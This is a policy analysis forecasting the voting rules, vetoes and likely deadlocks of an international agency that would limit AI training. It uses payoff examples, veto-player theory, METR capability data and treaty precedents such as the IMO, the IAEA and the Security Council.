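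An agency could check compliance partly by tracking the computing power used to train models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that because training a large model takes scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, regulators could track which companies were scaling up and roughly predict how capable their next models would be. This works best when larger training runs are the main source of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that better algorithms have contributed most in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. So a developer could stay below a limit on computing power and still build a much more capable model.

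Inspectors would also need to see things that companies keep secret. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company did this to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR is an American organisation that Anthropic chose to let in. An American company would presumably show much less to an international team with Chinese members, and a Chinese company would be just as careful with Americans. Koremenos and colleagues consider the combination of a temptation to cheat and uncertainty about others' behaviour substantially worse than either problem alone.

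### Disagreement about what to limit

States would also know little about the effects of a limit, because even specialists disagree about how capable current models are. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold in the year that China's new AI organisation took to get from proposal to signature.

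The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates derived from METR's work with companies' internal results. When a model has to succeed 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models manage internally and 41 times as long as those Google's models manage.

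Part of the gap may come from the kind of task. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The pace of AI research is also uncertain. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A government that believed the low figure would see much less need for an agency than one that believed the high figure.

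Developers do not agree on what to measure either. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies accept shared limits on how capable their systems become, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought perplexity a better basis for limits than computing power, because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

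Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that perplexity does not capture. On the first objection, Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If other models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

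In *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, Lewis (2026) raises the more general concern that benchmarks can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. If so, a government would struggle to tell what it would give up by accepting a cap at a particular score.

This dispute makes the voting rule more important. If negotiators had a reliable measure, they could write the cap into the treaty and leave the agency little to vote on. Without one, they would have to leave the cap, and probably the measure, to later decisions. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty for breaking the rules, all of which an agency would have to settle.

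| Variable | Score for an agency that limits AI | Likely effect on the voting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Power asymmetry | Very high | More control for the United States and China |
| Distribution problem | High | Vetoes for states that expect to lose |
| Enforcement problem | High for limits, low for technical standards | Limits need the consent of those who could defy them |
| Uncertainty about behaviour | High | Disputes over who can order inspections |
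| Uncertainty about the state of the world | Very high | More power to block |
| Number of members | Anything from two to nearly 200 | Fewer individual vetoes as the number grows |

These scores are judgements, and Duffield's complaint that nobody has a scale for measuring uncertainty applies to them too. But the forecast depends less on uncertainty than on stakes and power asymmetry, for which the evidence is better. Even a government that could foresee every consequence of a training limit would want to block it if it would do that government serious harm.

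### What it takes to make a leading state join

Suppose a leading state supports 60% of the agency's decisions and gains 2 from each of those. It opposes the other 40% and loses 4 from each one that passes. The other members favour every proposal and would adopt all of them by majority vote. If the leading state obeys when it loses, majority rule is worth

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

to it per proposal. With a veto it blocks everything it opposes, so membership is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

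If the leading state would get 0 by staying out of the agency, it joins only if it has a veto. If it would get 1.5 by staying out, it doesn't join even with a veto. Each of the other members gains 2 from every decision adopted while the leading state is a member, but only 0.5 per proposal if it is not.

| Arrangement | Leading state | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| It joins under majority rule | −0.4 | 2 |
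| It joins with a veto | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| It stays out | 0 or 1.5 | 0.5 |

The other members prefer majority rule, but when the outside option is 0, the leading state would not join under that rule. They accept a veto for the leading state because their payoff is then 1.2, compared with 0.5 if they go ahead without it. They would continue to accept the veto unless the leading state supported a quarter or less of their proposals, since they would then do at least as well without it.

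At an outside option of 1.5, the leading state needs another 0.3 to join. Ten other members could each pay it 0.03 per proposal and still be much better off than if it stayed out. They could also try to make staying out less attractive, for example by refusing to trade chips or AI services with it. If they reduced its outside option to 1, the leading state would join with a veto. To make it accept majority rule, they would have to push its outside option below −0.4, so that staying out harmed it. That might work on a medium-sized country, but probably not on the United States or China.

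Other states can much more easily refuse the leading state a veto when little is at stake. If the leading state loses 1 instead of 4 when it is outvoted, majority rule is worth 0.8 to it. It would still prefer a veto, but if staying out is worth 0 to it, it would join without one, so the others have no reason to grant it. The leading state could therefore accept majority rule for some of the agency's tasks and insist on a veto for others, as the model of sensitive and technical decisions also implied.

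### A forecast for each task

In the table, high confidence means about an 80% chance that states would choose the rule if they created the agency, moderate means about 60%, and low about 40%. These figures are rough judgements too. Even where confidence is low, no other rule seems more likely.

| Task | Most likely rule | Confidence | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Majority of the experts, with no state veto | High | Findings that trigger limits automatically |
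| Technical standards | Consensus first, then two-thirds | High | Standards that decide who may buy or sell AI |
| Budget | Large majority that includes the main contributors | Moderate | Nearly equal contributions, or income from fees |
| Inspections | No vote on routine visits; the United States and China can each block others | Low | Ways of checking that reveal no secrets |
| Binding limits on training | Qualified majority, plus a veto for the United States and for China | High for the vetoes, moderate for the rest | A shock that frightened both governments |
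| Findings of violation | Qualified majority without the accused state; vetoes only over penalties | Low | Evidence that leaves no room for dispute |
| Charter amendment | At least two-thirds, including the United States and China | High | A first charter that expires after a few years |

A state that dislikes an assessment can ignore it, so it has less need for a veto. No government had a veto over the membership of the UN's AI panel, the nearest precedent. The experiment with coloured jars also supports letting experts object to an assessment without blocking it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a partial counterexample, because scientists write its full reports but governments approve the summaries line by line and by consensus. An AI agency may well do the same, with consensus for any summary that governments have to endorse.

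Technical standards need little enforcement, but each state may hold out for the standard that suits its own companies. That is a good reason not to give every state a veto. The nearest precedents are the International Organization for Standardization and China's AI organisation, and neither requires unanimity. But a safety standard that forbids the release of certain models is a limit, and states would want to decide it under the voting rule for limits.

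ITER requires unanimity to approve its budget, while the International Atomic Energy Agency requires only two-thirds. An AI agency would not lend money, so it would need full weighted voting less than a bank does, but two members would probably pay much of its costs. One solution would be to pass a budget only if two-thirds of the members approve it and those members together pay more than three-quarters of it. If the United States and China each paid a quarter, either could block the budget alone.

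The joining example describes an agency that sets binding limits. Both leading states have a great deal to lose and can do well outside the agency, and the other states gain little from limits that either one ignores. Security organisations often choose unanimity, but requiring it among forty members would block nearly every decision, so the agency would probably require a qualified majority and give each leading state a veto. The Seabed Authority's main investors gained a similar blocking power in 1994, although they hold it as a group. Other states might accept the two vetoes more readily if they also had some collective power to block decisions.

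Each leading state would probably also want a veto over relaxing a limit, because a relaxation could help its rival more. OpenAI's proposal assumes that limits loosen as safety methods improve, so votes to relax them might come up as often as votes to tighten them.

Inspections are harder to predict. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both the United States and China have joined, is strong evidence against the forecast. When one member requests an inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, so no state has a veto. But that treaty bans weapons its members have agreed to give up, whereas AI inspectors would examine a technology that both leading states want to keep developing. Anthropic's redactions suggest how much a developer thinks it could lose from disclosure alone.

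States could reduce this danger by writing into the treaty what inspectors may see on a routine visit. Routine visits would then need no vote, because each state would have consented when it signed. A visit to an undeclared data centre is the difficult case. If engineers could verify a training run without seeing the model or the code, the leading states would have less to lose and might accept a majority decision.

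An accused state that could veto the verdict would block any finding against it. The WTO's founders addressed this problem in trade disputes. Under the previous agreement, the losing side could block a ruling, but a WTO ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. An AI agency could adopt findings of fact in the same way and require the leading states' consent only for penalties. States might not accept this, because the facts may be unclear. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. A government that expects ambiguous evidence will not want its rivals' allies to interpret it by vote.

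The forecast for charter amendments is the most likely to hold, because the leading states would not accept vetoes that other members could later remove. The UN Charter requires two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, to ratify an amendment. A similar rule for an AI agency would also preserve the two vetoes long after they had stopped reflecting who leads in AI. A state that expects to become a leading developer might therefore demand a temporary charter, like Intelsat's first agreement.

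### Two powers, a coalition or everyone

The likely rules change quite a lot if the agency has far fewer or far more than forty members, or if China does not belong to it.

| Task | US-China core | US-led coalition | Universal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and standards | Both agree | Majority, or consensus | Consensus, then two-thirds |
| Budget | Both agree | Weighted by contribution | Two-thirds, including the main contributors |
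| Inspections and findings | Set out in the treaty | Qualified majority, including the United States | Small council that the leading states can block |
| Binding limits | Both agree | Qualified majority, including the United States | Small council with vetoes |
| Charter amendment | Both agree | Large majority, including the United States | Two-thirds, including the leading states |
| Overall confidence | High | Moderate | Low |

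If the United States and China were the only members, the choice of voting rule would hardly matter, because one vote out of two is not a majority and each would have a veto even under majority rule. If each supported 60% of proposals independently of the other, both would support 36%, and membership would be worth 0.72 to each in the joining example. If their interests clashed as much as those rates allow, both would support only 20%, and membership would be worth 0.4. Either figure is better than an outside option of 0, but membership would stop being worthwhile if what they could get alone improved much. They would probably limit the agreement to a few subjects and settle as much as possible in its text.

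For a US-led coalition without China, the nearest precedent is Intelsat, where the United States began with 61% of the votes. The US share in an AI coalition would probably be smaller, or its veto narrower, because the United States would need the countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. The coalition would probably spend more time on standards and export controls than on binding limits, because the United States would have little reason to restrain its own companies while Chinese companies were free to catch up. Members would then easily agree on a veto over binding limits, because none would expect to use it much.

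Vetoes would cause the most trouble in a universal body. If the United States and China each had a veto and their views were independent, 36% of proposals would pass and the other members would gain 0.72 per proposal, which is still more than the 0.5 they could get without the leading states. If the two disagreed as often as possible, the others would gain only 0.4 and would do better on their own.

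Britain, France and Russia might also ask for vetoes, since they have them in the Security Council. With five independent vetoes, fewer than 8% of proposals would pass, and the rule would be worth 0.16 to the other members. The other members would have good reason to refuse, but it would be awkward to explain to three permanent members why only two states should have vetoes. The agency could avoid this problem by giving the power to block to groups, such as the states with the most computing power, without naming any country.

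A universal agency would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but does not belong to the UN. China would almost certainly refuse to let Taiwan join as a state, so the agency would need some other way to obtain Taiwan's cooperation, whatever voting rule it adopted.

### Why the forecast could be wrong

A disaster could change what the leading states want. Suppose a serious AI accident led the leading state in the example to support 80% of the agency's decisions instead of 60%. Majority rule would then be worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to it, and it would join without a veto if its outside option were still 0. The other members would have no reason to concede a veto, since they would gain 2 per proposal under majority rule and only 1.6 with a veto. This increase of 20 percentage points in one government's support would reverse the forecast for the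 agency's most important task.

But a shock might also increase what a state could lose. If the accident convinced governments that AI could decide a war, the loss from being outvoted might rise from 4 to 10, and majority rule would again be worth −0.4, even with 80% support. At the end of the Second World War, a common fear made the Security Council's permanent members willing to create the United Nations, but they still insisted on vetoes so that they could not be outvoted.

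Companies may matter more than states. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that firms can be the relevant actors in an international problem, and that counting them can greatly increase the number of actors. A handful of companies know how to build the most capable AI models and hold the evidence about what those models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that these companies could each adopt common limits on their own, which would need no vote among governments. If they did, an agency might end up supervising rules the companies had already written.

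Moving the decision from states to companies would not necessarily get rid of vetoes, as the airlines' unanimity rule for fares showed. But it could change who holds them, and an American developer and a Chinese one might each have more power to block a limit than Britain or India. Governments would still have to admit foreign inspectors and punish companies that cheated. OpenAI has also turned to governments, with Altman telling the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. I expect companies to shape what their governments demand more than to replace them in negotiations.

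The hardest objection to answer is that no past agency has governed a technology changing this fast. The Seabed Authority could spend decades on rules for an industry that barely existed. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by nearly 80% between an AI agency's quarterly meetings. Delay would then be far more harmful than in the past agencies used as evidence, and Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning implies that states should accept a lower voting threshold when delay does more harm.

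Speed could just as easily make states insist on keeping their vetoes, because they might permanently lose a lead through a single bad decision. There is no good way to tell from history which effect would be stronger. States might avoid the choice by putting a formula in the treaty for the agency's staff to apply, so that a limit would change automatically when the evidence changed. The two leading states would then argue over the formula before signing, and much less would be left to vote on afterwards.

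## Where an AI agency would most likely deadlock

If binding limits needed both a qualified majority and the consent of the United States and China, the agency would often deadlock. How often it did would depend on how far apart its members' preferences were and on which policy was already in force when they voted.

### Limits that no vote can change

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a *veto player* as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change an existing policy. A policy's *winset* is the set of alternatives with enough support among members to replace it. A policy with an empty winset can't be replaced, and political scientists call the range of such policies the *gridlock interval*. Much of this work began with the United States Congress. In *Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel argues that the decisive vote there is the one that lets supporters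 override a president's veto or end a filibuster, rather than the one that completes a simple majority.

Suppose that limits on AI training range from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a complete halt). Five member states prefer limits of 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and each votes for whichever of two limits is closer to its own preference. If a change needs four votes, the members cannot change a limit of 4, because only three states want it stricter and only two want it looser. They can tighten a limit of 2, because every state except the one that prefers 1 wants it stricter.

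The table shows the gridlock interval under three rules and what the members would adopt if the middle member, at 5, wrote the proposal. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012) shows that the middle member gets an outcome as close to its own preference as the last member whose vote it needs will accept.

| Rule | Limits that cannot change | Adopted if there was no limit (0) | Adopted if there was a complete halt (10) |
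|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 to 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Four votes out of five | 3 to 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Simple majority | Only 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under unanimity, if no limit exists yet (position 0), the state at 1 will accept nothing stricter than 2, because 2 is as far from its preference as 0 is. If that state wrote the proposal, it would propose 1.

Special vetoes can widen the interval. If the states at 3 and 8 each had a veto on top of the four-vote rule, no limit between 3 and 8 could change. If the states at 5 and 6 had them instead, the interval would stay at 3 to 6. Tsebelis shows that a new veto makes no difference if its holder's preference lies between those of two existing veto-holders. The earlier calculation with five vetoes assumed that the states' views were independent, so it overstates the damage if Britain, France and Russia would usually stand between the United States and China.

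A member that opposes the agency altogether causes a different problem, because its constant opposition raises the share of the other members whose votes are needed. Suppose an agency has 40 members and needs 27 votes to pass a decision. If six members vote against everything, supporters need 27 of the other 34, or about 79% instead of two-thirds.

These results depend on putting every policy on a single scale. If members voted on limits and inspections together, a simple majority could nearly always find some package to replace the existing one, though a qualified majority might still find none.

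### Who benefits from the default

Tsebelis points out that gridlock is neither good nor bad, because anyone who likes the existing policy will want it to be hard to change. Under unanimity, the agency in the example ends up with a limit of 2 if it starts with no restrictions and 6 if it starts with a halt, a difference of four points. Switching from unanimity to the four-vote rule changes the result by three points in one case and one point in the other. The default outcome can therefore matter at least as much as the voting threshold.

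Whether a veto helps developers or those who want restraint depends on what the charter allows by default. Suppose an American company wants to train a very large model, and the United States and China each have a veto. If the charter allows training unless the agency forbids it, the United States can veto a prohibition and the company can go ahead. If the charter forbids such training unless the agency grants a licence, China can veto the licence and the company cannot train the model.

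Whaling shows how long a ban can last once it has become the default. The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to change its catch limits, and in 1982 it voted to set the limits for commercial whaling at zero. In 2006 its members declared by 33 votes to 32 that the ban was no longer necessary, but that was far short of the three quarters needed to lift it. Norway hunts under a formal objection to the ban, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

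Governments have recently fought over a default rule in shipping, under which the International Maritime Organization (IMO) presumes that they accept an amendment to its technical rules unless enough of them object. Blocking an amendment to the main safety convention takes objections from more than a third of the governments, or from governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. According to IMO's *Conventions*, amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. When governments had to accept each amendment explicitly, none of the amendments they adopted to the 1960 safety convention between 1966 and 1973 got enough acceptances to take effect.

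In October 2025 IMO members met to adopt a fuel standard and a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring governments to accept the measure explicitly (Riviera, *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*), so silence would have counted as refusal. This would probably have delayed the measure well beyond 2027, if it took effect at all, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a shipping association. The members never voted on the procedure. They voted 57 to 49 for Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework*.

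The founders of an AI agency would have even more reason to fight over the default, because it would determine whose interests each veto protected. The two leading states would probably insist that training stay legal unless the agency forbids it, because neither would want to let its rival shut down its industry by refusing licences. They also start from a strong position, since everything is allowed until there is a treaty. States that want restraint might still get a default ban on a few kinds of system that both leading states fear, such as models that could help people make biological weapons.

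### When the same limit has a different effect

A limit can become weaker or stricter in practice while its wording stays the same, which Callander and Krehbiel call *drift*. A cap on computing power, for example, weakens as developers find better algorithms. Suppose a cap starts at 5 on the scale and gradually weakens. Under the four-vote rule, members cannot restore it until it falls below 3. If it falls to 2.8, the state at 3 will accept an increase to 3.2 at most. With frequent votes, the limit would therefore stay near 3, although three of the five states want at least 5. Under unanimity, it would stay near 1.

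A cap on capability could drift the other way, becoming stricter than members thought necessary if better safety methods made powerful models less dangerous. It would then settle near 6 under the four-vote rule and near 8 under unanimity. A high voting threshold favours whichever side gains from drift, so founders who choose what to measure also partly choose who benefits from deadlock.

Members may even reject a change that all of them want. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2010) explains that this can happen because today's agreement becomes tomorrow's default. Suppose that after an accident, two states with vetoes would each gain 2 this year from a strict limit. There is a 50% chance that next year state A will want the old limit back. A would then lose 5 under the strict limit, and state B would veto any change. A's expected loss of 2.5 is larger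 than its gain of 2, so it rejects the strict limit, even though both states want it this year.

Dziuda and Loeper find that this fear can stop all change, even between states with very similar preferences, if they are patient enough. The fear also grows stronger when a change needs more votes, and *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) finds the same when conditions are more volatile. Both factors would make deadlock more likely in an agency that needed broad agreement to regulate a fast-changing technology.

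### The most likely stalemates

The ranking below is by how likely a given attempt is to fail. Like the forecast of voting rules, it assumes that both leading states have come to accept some kind of agency.

| Rank | Decision | Chance of stalemate | What continues in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revising seats, weights or vetoes | Almost certain | The old distribution of power |
| 2 | Finding a leading state in violation and penalising it | Very high | The suspected training |
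| 3 | Agreeing the charter | High | Training without common limits |
| 4 | Tightening or loosening a limit | High, but lower after a shared shock | A limit that no longer fits |

An AI agency would most likely deadlock over revising seats or voting weights, because the states that would lose power have to consent. The IMF's members agreed in 2010 to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the change took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it. Even changes that threaten nobody can take years. An amendment that gave one of the IMO's committees a permanent place in its founding treaty took from 1991 to 2008 to enter into force, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. Changes to the articles on IMO council seats took from 1993 to 2002, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*. No state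 can veto such amendments, but two-thirds of the members have to accept them. If power among an AI agency's members shifted within a few years, a rising state would probably still be waiting for its seat when another state overtook it.

A leading state accused of cheating could veto any penalty. Iran has no veto, but states that do have helped it. On 9 September 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, where no state has a veto, voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its nuclear obligations (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran, although eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for it (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The case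 supports voting on facts separately from penalties, since the finding passed, but it also suggests that a finding alone may change little.

The charter would be hard to agree on because it would settle the default, the voting rule and the first limits together. States also bargain harder over terms they expect to last. It ranks third because negotiators can trade one subject for another, leave some questions open and try again later, as they did over seabed mining.

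Votes to change limits are the least likely to deadlock, because members would already have accepted that limits are necessary, and because an outdated limit eventually becomes unacceptable to enough of them. But AI is changing so quickly that these votes would come up far more often than the others. Deadlock over limits would therefore probably do the most harm once the agency existed, even if each vote had a better chance of success.

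Deadlock on one subject can also spread to others. By August 2026, the Iran dispute had kept the Security Council from agreeing on that year's committee chairs for a record eight months (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). In the shipping talks, three uncontroversial amendments stalled because they were in the same package as the emissions charge. An AI agency would run the same risk if it put routine updates and major limits into one package.

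### Deadlock and defiance

Lowering the voting threshold makes deadlock, in which members take no decision, less likely. But it can also lead more members to defy decisions by ignoring them, because more decisions pass against the wishes of states that nobody can force to comply.

Organisations sometimes accept deadlock to avoid defiance. When IMO members met again in December 2026, most, including China, Brazil and the EU, still supported the emissions scheme, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). No member had a veto, but the scheme's supporters did not force a vote. They approved the outline of a weaker scheme as the basis for further talks, with measures starting in 2029 at the earliest. IMO secretary-general Arsenio Dominguez argued that a forced decision could make it harder to agree later on guidelines,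 verification and certification, as Gao (2026) reported in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. An AI agency would need similar technical cooperation from outvoted states.

The sanctions on Iran have led to both problems. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, provided that the old sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Under this default, Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return in September 2025, but they refused to accept it. A year later, Russia told the Council that the resolution had expired in October 2025 and that there was no legal basis for the meeting. The experts' mandate, by contrast, would end unless the Council renewed it, so the two countries' vetoes were enough to end it. A well-designed default can produce a decision that a veto-holder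 opposes, but it cannot make that state cooperate.

A cautious government might consider a deadlock, which everyone can see, less dangerous than a strict limit on AI that inspectors could not check. A rival could break such a limit in secret, and states that kept to it because they believed the rival did too could fall behind without knowing it.

A state that loses a vote can also announce that it will leave and, as Daßler and colleagues point out, use the notice period to renegotiate its terms. They also argue that exit clauses do more damage in organisations that benefit everyone, as an AI agency would if its limits prevented a disaster. A leading state's threat to leave could therefore work almost as well as a veto.

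### Remedies that veto-holders might accept

**Expiry dates.** In the example with states A and B, A would accept the strict limit if it expired after a year, because B could not keep it in place against A's wishes. Dziuda and Loeper find that an automatic expiry date usually leaves members better off. The leading states would probably accept an expiry date readily if training became unrestricted again when a limit expired, since each could then end the limit by refusing to renew it.

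For the same reason, other states would have good grounds to object. The WTO's ban on digital customs duties shows that temporary rules can last a long time but may end suddenly. As a compromise, an expired limit could fall back to a moderate one instead of to nothing. In the five-state example, a fallback of 4 would stay at 4 even under unanimity. States would argue over the fallback when they wrote the charter, but they would have to settle it only once. They could also give inspectors a mandate that lasts as long as the limit does, so that nobody could end the monitoring separately, as Russia and China did with the panel on Iran.

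**Automatic adjustment.** States that cannot agree on a new limit might still agree to let a formula or an independent staff correct the existing one for drift. Callander and Krehbiel show why. Suppose a limit of 5 will be worth either 4 or 6 next year, with equal probability. Members cannot credibly promise to restore it, because whichever side gains from the drift will block the correction. But if they dislike large departures from their preferences much more than small ones, they would all prefer a limit that stays at 5 to this gamble.

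If losses grow with the square of the distance, the five states would all delegate the task to staff who held the limit anywhere between about 4.92 and 5.06. If the drift could be two points either way, they would accept any limit between about 4.68 and 5.24. Faster change therefore makes deadlock more harmful but also makes states more willing to delegate.

The model assumes that nobody knows which way the drift will go, but governments can be fairly sure that a cap on computing power will weaken. If the five states knew that their cap would weaken by one point, they would delegate only to a staff that held it between about 4.46 and 4.54, roughly halfway between the present limit and the weakened one. The state that wants the loosest limit would gain by waiting, so it has to get something in return for delegating.

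Callander and Krehbiel designed the model for Congress and its regulatory agencies. A state could ignore an international staff more easily than a company can ignore a regulator. In their model, the high threshold also stops members from taking back the power they delegated. The leading states would probably see that as losing their vetoes, so they would be more likely to accept a formula with narrow bounds than a staff with wide discretion. They would also have to agree on a measure, which AI developers have not managed to do.

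Voting power may be easier to adjust automatically. Each Intelsat member's votes depended on its use of the satellites, so they could change without a new treaty. An AI agency could tie votes, or the power to block decisions, to each state's share of the world's computing power. A leading state that feared decline would probably ask for a minimum share of the votes, as the United States did in Intelsat's first agreement.

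States are more likely to accept a lower voting threshold for technical updates than any other remedy, because they have already accepted one elsewhere. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, two-thirds of the parties can speed up cuts in chemicals that the treaty already covers. The two-thirds must include majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the decision binds parties that voted against it. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The EU's experience suggests that a lower threshold can make a large difference. Tsebelis credits the wider use of qualified majority voting after 1987 with helping governments pass hundreds of laws and complete the single market within five years.

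It is hard to decide what counts as technical. The shipping emissions charge was formally an amendment to a technical annex, but some governments thought a measure that would raise so much money went beyond the convention's purpose. In an AI agency, a new method of counting computing power might look like a routine correction but halve the size of the models companies could train. The leading states would probably demand the right to move such a proposal to the stricter procedure. If they could do this whenever they liked, they would have a veto over technical updates as well. The charter could instead define a technical update by its effect, for example as one that changes the amount of permitted training by no more than 10% a year.
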